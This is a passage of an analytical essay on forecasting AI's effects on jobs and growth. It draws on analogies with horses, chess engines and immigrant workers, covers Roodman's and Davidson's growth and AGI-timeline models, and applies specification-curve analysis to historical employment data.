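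Demand was clearly elastic, since people asked many new questions once answers were nearly free. That demand didn't protect the people who used to answer questions for a living. But answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and losing that part didn't put him out of work. So far his experience has been more like that of bank tellers, who kept working alongside cash machines, than that of horses, which engines replaced.

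### Why steady progress can bring a sudden change

Jones argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly, and he uses chess to show how this can happen. Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings. If a person has rating H and a computer has rating M, the person's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − H)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Jones says that computers' ratings improved by 50 points a year. The table applies that rate to a person whose rating stays the same.

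| Years before or after the ratings are equal | Person's lead in points | Person's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 before | 500 | 94.7% |
| 5 before | 250 | 80.8% |
| Equal | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 after | −250 | 19.2% |
| 10 after | −500 | 5.3% |

In the first ten years shown, the person's score drops by 5 percentage points, and in the next ten by 45. The computer's progress is the same throughout. The speed of the change depends on how close the contest is:

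yearly change in E = −50 × (ln 10 / 400) × E(1 − E)

When the ratings are equal, the person's expected score falls by about 7 percentage points a year. Twenty years earlier, it falls by less than a tenth of a point a year, a drop too small to notice in ordinary results. A forecaster who followed the ratings could have predicted when they would be equal, but one who looked only at who was winning would have had almost no warning.

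Jones exaggerates how quickly human chess players lost their lead over computers. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. With computers gaining 50 Elo points a year, the grandmaster's expected score would take about fifteen years to fall from 90 percent to 10 percent, and would still be 34 percent after ten years.

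The starting figure also looks too high. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he drew two matches in 2003 against programs running on commercially available servers. If the two sides were equal in 2003, the formula gives him a score of about 70 percent in 2000. Jones may have had weaker home computers in mind. Kasparov's dates fit the formula better. He says matches against computers held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, and under the formula the person's score would fall from 81 to 19 percent over a ten-year period centred on the point of equality.

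Even in chess, computers didn't overtake every professional at once. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, while a grandmaster needs 2500. A computer gaining 50 points a year would take seven years to gain those 351 points. Machines therefore take longer to replace workers when the workers differ more in ability or their jobs differ more in difficulty. American farms, for example, varied a great deal. In 1950, 69 percent of farms around the Great Lakes had a tractor, but only 23 percent did in the South Atlantic states, where many farms were small and labour was cheap.

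The chess comparison also leaves out cost. An employer may prefer a worse machine if it is cheap enough, and Jones estimates that the model that answers his colleagues' questions costs a thousandth of what he does. An employer may also keep people after a machine overtakes them, because of liability or because customers insist. The formula shows why steady technical progress can suddenly change whether people or machines do a task better, but not when employers will act on the difference.

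### When human and computer worked together

For some years, people working with computers played the best chess. Optimists cite this to argue that AI will make workers more valuable. Pessimists reply that the partnership was a brief stage before the person became useless. There is good evidence that these teams were once the best players, but the evidence that the person later became useless is poor.

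Kasparov organised the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998, in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers could spot tactical errors for both men, which removed one of Kasparov's advantages. So a machine that only helps people can still reduce the value of being better than one's colleagues.

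In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who were skilled at directing the machines to examine the right positions.

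*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares performances in the eight major freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with a nearly equal number by computers playing alone. It judges the moves using Stockfish 4, a strong program from 2013. The freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average size of error. Choosing the same move as a later program is an imperfect sign of quality, so the tournament results are better evidence that human help won games.

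Human-computer teams were still winning in 2014, later than people sometimes assume. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament of 30 invited players from freestyle, correspondence and pure computer chess, who could use any hardware and software they liked. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers came first. They may have won because of human judgment, but better preparation or faster machines may also explain the result.

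The record is thin after that. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for the game, lists one more large event in 2017 and complains that the later tournaments lacked continuity. No regular series of open contests lasted long enough to show the year in which human help stopped mattering. This case is unusual among unfinished ones because observation ended when organisers stopped holding regular contests.

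Engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a move than to improve it. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, gives some indirect evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a longtime player recalls winning a 1996 event with nine more wins than losses. Top-level correspondence games now nearly always end in draws. That suggests human help adds little, but it may also mean that near-perfect play leads to a draw, in which case no one could show an advantage.

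The teams clearly helped from 2005, probably until at least 2014, and add little or nothing now. Farms went through a similar stage. The share of farms with both tractors and draft animals rose from 19 percent in 1940 to 25 percent in 1945, then fell to 20 percent by 1954. Olmstead and Rhode call such farms an evolutionary stage between all-horse and all-tractor farming. A study that ended in 1945 could have concluded that farms would keep using horses and tractors together.

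In most jobs, a person's contribution may last longer than it did in chess. A chess program has the rules and the full position, and every game ends with a clear result. An AI system advising a company may lack information that only the staff have, and it may take years to find out whether its advice was good. Chess shows that teamwork between people and machines can disappear even after years of success, but it is a poor guide to how long such teamwork will last in other professions.

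### People are not horses

The usual reply to Jones is that people own property, vote and buy things, while horses did none of these. These differences are real, but some concern people's incomes and others concern their jobs. Horses had no income apart from their feed and shelter, so for them a job and an income were the same thing. But a society could stop needing most people's work and still give them a good living.

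Brynjolfsson and McAfee say that people can live on income from capital, such as shares in the companies that own the machines. The main problem, which they also point out, is that the poorest half of a society typically owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth, as the economist Thomas Piketty found. Whether the poorest half could live on income from capital therefore depends on growth as well as ownership. If all income came from capital and was divided in proportion to wealth, the poorest half would get about 5 percent of it. That would equal 10 percent of today's total income if the economy doubled in size and 50 percent if it grew to ten times its size, in which case the poorest half could be better off than now.

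Voters can also change how income is distributed. Alaskans voted two to one to create a fund from oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt if governments ignore them. Horses could not vote or revolt, so their history is no guide to what voters will do. But a dividend replaces lost wages without restoring demand for labour, so it addresses poverty better than unemployment.

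Horses also created demand, through their owners, but they were replaced anyway. Working animals on and off farms once ate the produce of about 27 percent of American cropland. The land needed for their feed fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode think the tractor's effect on land use almost surely lowered farm prices. People differ from horses because they can choose whom to buy from, but they need money to do so, and most working people get it from wages.

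Like people, horses could change jobs. Those that lost coach routes to the railway could pull carts to the station instead. They ran out of alternatives only when engines could also do local haulage and farm work. Retraining helps workers in the same way, as long as machines can't do the new job.

Farmers who owned horses weren't fully protected either. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving the annual labour of 1.7 million farm workers, and that without it there would have been at least 956,000 more farms. Many of these people left farming for better work in towns. Comparing today's workers with horse owners therefore gives reason for hope only if other employers are hiring.

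Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, offers the most detailed reply about jobs. An economist, he says that the step from "AI can do the tasks" to "people are obsolete" leaves out several others:

1. AI has to do the whole job cheaply and reliably, since a job is more than a list of tasks.
2. The lower price must not increase sales enough to preserve the jobs.
3. The money customers save must not go to other products that need workers.
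4. This has to happen across the whole economy, including work where people want a human being.

Demand for labour is above zero if any link in any product's supply chain still includes a person. He points out that the industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their value to workers, while those that buy the least pay 55 percent. As Americans grew richer, they moved their spending from goods to services, which use more labour. In experiments he cites, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had.

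These are good reasons to doubt that demand for people will vanish, but avoiding that outcome is too low a standard. Horses never disappeared, but few people would consider three million underused horses a good result. Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that labour gets 30 percent of the remaining 15 percent, leaving workers with at least 4.5 percent of all income. If labour gets about 60 percent today, output would have to grow thirteenfold to keep total wages level at that share. The evidence from software is also limited, because past software needed people to operate it. The taste for human-made art is weak evidence that customers will want people to prepare their tax returns.

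Albrecht takes seriously an objection from Philip Trammell, who doubts that spending on human services will hold up in the long run because AI may keep inventing products that compete for the same money and time. Trammell compares this to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to below a fifth as new drinks appeared, even though many buyers stayed loyal. Albrecht answers that AI's products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. That is true if spending on human work is to fall to zero, but a smaller share of spending could still leave many people without a decent wage.

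Comparative advantage also protected horses less than it might seem to. Suppose a horse's daily work frees a tractor to do other work worth $1, but the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep. The horse is still useful, but its owner loses 50 cents a day by keeping it. Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables and care. By 1944 farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than they had around 1920. Similarly, cheap AI might lower many prices without lowering rent.

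### When the new competitors are people

AI companies often describe their systems as new workers, so the arrival of a large number of human workers is a useful comparison. The best-known case is the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when about 125,000 Cubans came to the United States in a few months and Miami's workforce grew by about 7 percent. In a 1990 study, the economist David Card compared Miami with four similar cities and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of Miami's less-skilled workers.

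George Borjas later looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school and found that their wages had dropped 10 to 30 percent. Other economists replied that his sample was very small and that the mix of men in the survey had changed at about the same time. Both sides use the same dates but disagree about whom to count. Card's result is probably the better guide to Miami as a whole, though a small group could have suffered without affecting his averages.

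Trade with China did more lasting harm. Imports from China grew quickly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American factories that made similar goods closed or shrank. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three colleagues estimated in 2016 that this competition had reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Autor and others have since tracked the affected places, and the people who worked there, through 2019.

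| Measure in the places most exposed to Chinese imports | By about 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | Fell | Fell further |
| Total jobs | Fell | Recovered fully |
| Share of adults with a job | Fell | Still lower |
| Earnings of the original workers | Fell | Not fully recovered |

A study of total employment with data through 2010 would have found lasting damage, while one with data through 2019 could have reported a complete recovery. But most of the new jobs were in services such as health care and retail, and they went largely to young people and immigrants who had not been working there when the factories closed. The places recovered far better than the workers who had lost their jobs. Similarly, telephone operators had a harder time finding other work than those who came after them.

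Offshoring shows that jobs can stay where they are even when people elsewhere could do them. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could be done from abroad, either already or within a decade or two. He cautioned that most of them might never move, and most didn't, even though the foreign workers were capable and could learn new tasks. Language, trust and the difficulty of managing a team in another time zone limited offshoring. AI has fewer problems with language and time zones, but employers still have to trust it.

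New human workers also create demand, which may explain part of the difference between Miami and the factory towns. The Cubans spent their wages in Miami, where they needed homes, food and haircuts, while Chinese factory workers spent most of theirs in China. An AI system has no wages to spend, though its owners may spend the profits and its operators buy chips and electricity. Whether that money is spent in the displaced workers' towns could matter as much as how many jobs AI takes.

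### Which comparison fits best?

The five tests for a reference class give different answers for the three comparisons.

| Test | Engines and horses | Computers and chess players | New workers and existing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the substitute do the whole job? | Eventually | Yes, if the job is to find good moves | Yes |
| Can it do new tasks too? | Mostly physical ones | No | Yes |
| How fast do cost and supply change? | Over decades on farms, faster in cities | Over years, and any PC can run the program | Over months or years, up to the number of people available |
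| Can those displaced move to other work? | No, once engines were general enough | Players can still compete with each other | Often, but many factory workers did badly |
| Did anyone choose the case without regard to its outcome? | No | No | Partly |

New workers are the only substitutes here that can learn almost any task, including tasks that didn't exist when they arrived. In that respect they resemble a general cognitive substitute more closely than any machine does. Their history is also the most reassuring of the three, at least for total employment. But a new worker needs sleep and a wage and takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the computing power. The Miami result comes from a 7 percent increase in the workforce, so we can't assume it would hold for a 700 percent increase made up of workers who accept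 almost no pay.

The replacement of horses is a better comparison if AI keeps getting cheaper and its supply has no natural limit. It is a poor guide to what would happen to people afterwards, because horses were their owners' capital. Chess is the clearest example of how fast machines can overtake people at one well-defined task, but professional players survived because spectators want to watch people compete. Other professions would be equally safe only if their customers cared as much about who did the work.

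Writers choose the horse and chess as examples already knowing how each case turned out. The nearest human equivalent to the horse is the elevator operator, the only occupation on Bessen's list that automation largely eliminated. But we can't use the list to estimate how often machines that can do a whole job eliminate the occupation until someone also identifies the jobs that such machines could have taken over but didn't.

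## Estimating growth and AI arrival dates from history

The cases of horses, chess players and new workers suggest what might happen once AI can do whole jobs, but not when. Forecasters have tried to estimate dates from two longer records. One is the growth of the world economy, which should speed up greatly if AI can do most work. The other is the history of research, which gives some idea of how long scientists take to reach very ambitious goals. Both methods produce numbers, so it is easy to check how much the estimate changes with the start date or the reference class.

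### Two hundred years or ten thousand

American income per person has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) calls it remarkable that long-run growth stayed so close to its trend through two world wars, the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system and several crashes.

World output looks quite different over a longer period. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimates that it grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, and the latest took 19. Roodman was then at Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy.

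| Data | Pattern | If the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person since 1820 | 1.7% growth a year | Income doubles every 41 years |
| World output in recent decades | Growth settles near 2.5% a year | Output doubles every 28 years |
| World output since 10,000 BCE | Growth rises with the size of the economy | Output becomes infinite around 2047 |
| World output over 2 million years | Growth jumps from one steady rate to a faster one | After the next jump, output doubles within days |

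The American figure comes from Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The recent world figure comes from *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), which fits a curve to World Bank data.

The last row is the work of Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about the outside view. In 2000 he modelled world output as a sum of exponentials, which he called growth modes:

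output = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/d₃)

The modes correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry, and each has its own starting size *a* and doubling time *d*. A mode with a short doubling time can start too small to notice and still overtake the others.

Hanson compared past growth modes and projected the next one. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that output doubled every 200,000 years among hunters, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 10 years in industrial economies. The doubling time would have shrunk 200-fold and then 100-fold. Another 100-fold drop would bring it to about five weeks, and another 200-fold drop would bring it to about 18 days. Hanson's projection rests on only two past jumps.

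Roodman replaced the jumps with a single rule, in which the growth rate depends on output Y:

growth rate = s × Y^B

If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Counting from 2019, the first four doublings on his curve take roughly 9, 6, 4 and 3 years. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many doublings fit into 28 years, and output reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman also built random shocks into his model, hoping they would make the explosion avoidable. They added a margin of 16 years either way, but the explosion remained almost certain.

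Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could speed up enormously or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then crashed.

### Cutting off the early or late years

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but the curve fit the data they had well. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

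Roodman tested his own curve by fitting it only to the years up to 1700, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of his simulations. He then added the data one date at a time, and output in 1870 and 1913 was still above the 90th percentile. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. If the curve were right, its errors would be random, but growth was faster than expected for a century and has been slower than expected for three decades. This pattern suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break in the trend.

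Leaving out the early years can hide acceleration and show only a slowdown. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) finds that world output from 1700 to 2003 accelerated at first, then moved to a slower path. A forecaster who uses only the most recent decades sees no acceleration.

On Roodman's curve, world output should have grown by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026 and should reach double its 2019 level by 2028. Actual growth has fallen far short of that. A believer in the curve can call this another pause, like earlier ones that ended in a burst of growth, so the curve is as hard to refute as the horse analogy.

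### Can the early figures support a forecast?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, objects that the early data are too weak to show a smooth acceleration. The output figure for 10,000 BCE is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence, and the next figure is for 5,000 years later. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output estimates before then are mainly population estimates. Roodman quotes the historians whose population figures are widely used, who half-jokingly admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

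Small errors in the early data matter because growth was so slow. If output doubled every 2,000 years, it grew by 0.035 percent a year. If the population in 10,000 BCE was 8 million instead of 4 million, growth over the next 5,000 years was lower by 0.014 percentage points a year, or 40 percent of that rate. The economy clearly grows far faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the data can't easily distinguish growth that sped up gradually from growth that was slow for millennia and jumped once, around 1800. Gradual acceleration would give much more reason to expect further acceleration than a single jump would.

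Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, has an answer that depends much less on the early figures. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years by how people responded to higher output. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then, in the demographic transition, richer families began having fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more people and growth stopped accelerating.

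An example from Roodman shows how strong this loop can be. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, output quadruples to 4, because the economy has twice the other inputs and technology that is twice as good. Investment then quadruples, all four triple, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, doubling the other inputs would only have doubled output.

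In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that good ideas get harder to find, so the number of people looking for them has to keep growing just to keep economic growth steady. He is therefore not surprised that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but the country's research workforce grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. The research workforce can't keep growing forever if the population stops growing. If AI could do research, higher output would again pay for more researchers, in the form of computers, and economic growth could start to accelerate.

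This answers Garfinkel's objection to the idea of explosive growth but not his objection to the date. The year 2047 comes from the fitted curve. Without the curve, the date depends on when AI can do most research, and on whether something else, such as energy or clinical trials, then holds growth back.

Growth forecasts that account for AI still differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios that start from growth of about 2 percent a year. In the most cautious, AI raises annual growth by 0.12 percentage points for a decade. In another, growth climbs to 18 percent by 2045. The paper also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks 30 percent or more is possible. The cautious forecast looks normal compared with the past two centuries, while the higher ones look less strange if the comparison goes back ten thousand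 years, but neither record shows what AI can do.

### A formula for when AI matches people

Davidson's other forecast, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), concerns when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, for no more than a person would cost. He wanted a *prior*, a probability to start from before looking at detailed evidence. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, and learned each year only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded.

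In its simplest form, the method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let p be the chance that a forecaster would have given the first year. A first-year chance of 1/300 is like having already seen 300 trials and one success. Every real year of failure adds a trial without adding a success, so after n failed years

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

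The chance of another failure next year is one minus that:

(1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n)

For the following year, n is larger by one, so the chance of failure is (1/p + n) / (1/p + n + 1). When these two fractions are multiplied, the term 1/p + n cancels. The same thing happens with each further year, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator:

chance of m more failures = (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n + m − 1)

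Subtracting this from one gives the formula:

chance of success within m years = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, researchers had gone 64 years without success, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of success in those 16 years is 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2 percent. It is 8.9 percent with a first-year chance of 1/100, and 1.5 percent with 1/1000.

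Davidson used four reference classes to choose p. The last column below applies the formula to each of his values.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
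| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson considered ambitious research goals the most relevant class. He listed 11 that scientists had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. But he chose them because they had succeeded, and he tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate by assuming only a 25 percent chance of success in the first century.

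The other classes have different weaknesses. The limit for transformative technologies assumes only two such events in history. The limit for technologies under development is a check on the method, because if ten fields each had a good chance of transforming the world, the formula would predict more revolutions than anyone expects. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building a general-purpose mind. Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

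### When the start date matters

The field's founding is a natural starting year, but Davidson also considered 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Someone who thinks serious progress began with AlexNet could start in 2012, which leaves only eight years without success by the end of 2020.

| First-year chance | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
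|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The top row uses Laplace's rule, a standard formula for a forecaster who knows nothing about the chance of success. The rule starts with a first-year chance of 1/2, so only the record of failure gives reason to doubt that success is near. Sixty-four failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. Moving the start to 2012 removes 56 of those failures, which lowers the forecast's denominator from 81 to 25 and more than triples the forecast.

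A forecaster who gives AGI a 1/300 chance in the first year already expects it to take centuries, so 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Moving the start date changes the denominator from 379 to 323, which raises the forecast by less than one percentage point.

Laplace's rule is a poor choice here because it would have given the Dartmouth researchers an unreasonably high 50 percent chance of success in their first year. It also implies a 91 percent chance within ten years, which becomes 99 percent if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, and 83 percent if each lasts two years. A forecast shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Davidson avoids the problem by choosing the chance of success in the first trial to match a judgment about a fixed period, such as a 25 percent chance in the first century, so that a shorter trial gets a smaller chance.

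Very early start dates need another adjustment, because a year of Bronze Age effort contributed far less to computing than a year in the 1990s. If we start in 5000 BCE, when people were arguably already trying to automate their work, and count every year equally, the central forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. When Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the forecast was 3.1 percent.

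The start date therefore matters much less here than it does for bank tellers, as long as the first-year chance is low. The choice of reference class, which sets that chance, matters more. Within Davidson's preferred range, that choice changes the forecast sixfold, while moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 changes it by less than half.

### The forecasts of 2021

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because the field was growing quickly. Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent increase in total research effort as a trial, which raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest system raised it to about 15 percent. He combined these methods, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. His central estimate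 for 2100 was 20 percent.

Colleagues who considered the technology itself gave much higher numbers. In a draft cited by Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated a chance of about 50 percent by 2050, and 80 percent by 2100, of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, estimated a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, and about 50 percent by 2060, of AI that could automate scientific progress. He used Davidson's prior to test whether such forecasts were too wild to take seriously, and concluded that they weren't, because the prior was lower than his own figures but not hugely lower.

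A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" for AGI and called the method useless. AGI surely does require many advances that build on each other, and it could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson tried models in which researchers had to solve several separate problems. When he kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 5.4 percent with two problems and 6.9 percent with a hundred, compared with 4.2 percent in the simple model. These models give AGI a low chance in the early years and a higher one later. They also assume that the forecaster doesn't know how many of the problems are already solved, which has become much harder to defend.

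### Has direct evidence replaced the prior?

Davidson's prior falls every year that AGI doesn't arrive, whatever else happens. If 2026 ends without AGI, the simple version with a first-year chance of 1/300 gives a 10/379 chance, or 2.6 percent, that it arrives in the ten years to 2036. In 2021 the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Over those years AI became able to write software and prove new theorems, but the formula counts six failures, as it would if research had stood still. Davidson calculated in advance that his full model's central estimate for AGI by 2036 would also fall, from 8.0 to 4.6 percent, if there were no AGI by 2025.

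He had explained that nobody should use such a prior to guess the next iPhone's release date after Apple has announced it. It is also a poor tool when people can measure how much of a task is finished, or when the event has clear warning signs. In 2021, his examples of tasks far beyond AI included writing a novel and conducting scientific research. AI can now do parts of both.

Forecasters have largely moved on to direct evidence. The AI Futures Project, for example, based its 2025 forecast of self-improving AI on trends in what AI could do. According to his page at the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson himself published an article in September 2026 arguing that shortages of data will slow an "intelligence explosion" but not prevent one. That argument concerns how AI research works, which his prior deliberately left out.

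The prior can still show how strong the direct evidence has to be. A 2.6 percent chance is odds of about 1 to 37, so to reach even odds of AGI by 2036, a forecaster must think AI's recent progress is 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the required ratio falls to 17, and with 1/1000 it rises to 107. Those ratios are demanding, but systems that do a growing share of AI research could be strong enough evidence, because they are much less likely to appear decades before AGI than shortly before it.

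The prior is now nearly irrelevant to forecasts of the next ten years, because how well AI handles long, open-ended work without supervision is far more informative than the number of years since 1956. The prior would matter more if progress stalled for a decade or two, since forecasters would then have less idea how much remained to be done. Even then, the failures so far would be weak grounds for confidence that AGI was centuries away. In Davidson's model, such confidence has to come mostly from believing, before anyone tried, that the problem was extraordinarily hard.

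## Testing the conclusion against every reasonable choice

Davidson recalculated his AGI forecast for several start dates and reference classes, so readers could see which choice mattered most. Anyone who argues about AI from the history of bank tellers or horses can do the same with employment figures. Psychologists and social scientists use two closely related methods to make such comparisons, multiverse analysis and the specification curve.

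### Running every defensible version

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis for every combination that makes sense, and reports all the results. Three measures of employment, two start dates, three end dates and two reference classes already give 36 versions of the analysis.

Some defensible options do not belong in the same analysis. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) call an option defensible if a researcher could justify it as the only analysis in a paper. Options are equivalent only if they are also interchangeable, for example because they measure the same thing. The total number of tellers and the number per branch are both defensible measures, but mixing them would make the history look unstable when only the question had changed.

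Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, plot the results from lowest to highest and mark under each one the choices that produced it. They tried this on a 2014 study that found hurricanes with more feminine names killed more people, supposedly because people took them less seriously. The original researchers had left out the two deadliest storms, rated each name's femininity on a scale, and chosen one of several statistical models. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the same storms.

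The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more. It was positive in 1,704 versions and negative in 24. Nearly all the versions agreed because they reused the same few storms, so their agreement isn't strong support for the original study. Only 37 versions were statistically significant. Simonsohn and colleagues then shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, so that any link between names and deaths was due to chance, and 425 of the shuffled datasets gave at least 37 significant results.

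The method can also confirm a finding. In an experiment on job applications, CVs with distinctively Black names got fewer replies in all 90 versions of the analysis, and the difference was significant in 85. Shuffling the names among the CVs almost never produced results as strong.

Committing to one analysis in advance prevents a researcher from picking the most flattering result, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the conclusion. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing to all the reasonable analyses instead.

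### A grid of five cases

The grid below applies the idea to tellers, cotton workers, steelworkers, horses and telephone operators. It is only an illustration, because anyone choosing these cases and dates today already knows how the histories turned out.

Each case has two start dates. Tellers start in 1977, the year of Citibank's ATM push, or in 1980, the year Autor starts from. Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* dates the power loom's arrival in American mills to 1814 and cites a historian who describes factories as familiar landmarks in New England by 1840, so cotton starts with the count for 1820 or 1840. American steelmakers adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and by 1883 steel rails cost less than iron ones, so steel starts in 1860 or 1890. Horses start in 1840, after the first railways, or in 1900, when cars were still rare. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns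 to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022) dates the invention of mechanical switching to 1889 and AT&T's first dial telephones to 1919, so telephone operators start with the next available count after each date, 1910 or 1920.

| Case and start | Early end | Middle end | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers, 1977 | +27% (2002) | +35% (2010) | −18% (2025) |
| Tellers, 1980 | +5% (2002) | +12% (2010) | −32% (2025) |
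| Cotton, 1820 | +3,650% (1920) | +2,400% (1960) | +33% (2011) |
| Cotton, 1840 | +525% (1920) | +317% (1960) | −78% (2011) |
| Steel, 1860 | +970% (1920) | +1,133% (1960) | +133% (2011) |
| Steel, 1890 | +209% (1920) | +256% (1960) | −33% (2011) |
| Horses and mules, 1840 | +486% (1920) | +223% (1940) | −29% (1960) |
| Horses and mules, 1900 | +17% (1920) | −35% (1940) | −86% (1960) |
| Operators, 1910 | +149% (1930) | +110% (1940) | n/a |
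| Operators, 1920 | +35% (1930) | +13% (1940) | n/a |

If we count the horses as employed, employment rose in 21 of the 28 cells (75 percent). We can see which choice matters most by sorting the cells by each choice in turn.

| Choice | Cells showing a rise |
|---|---|
| Earlier start | 12 of 14 |
| Later start | 9 of 14 |
| Early end | 10 of 10 |
| Middle end | 9 of 10 |
| Late end | 2 of 8 |

The result depends mostly on the end date. In the four cases that have all three end dates, employment rises in eight out of eight comparisons with the early date but only two out of eight with the late one. The start date changes the sign in only three places. Two of them are in 2011, when cotton and steel employment was above its level at the earlier start but below its level at the later one. These are large shifts in the dates, but when Bessen made small changes to the final year of his estimates,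 the general rise and fall remained.

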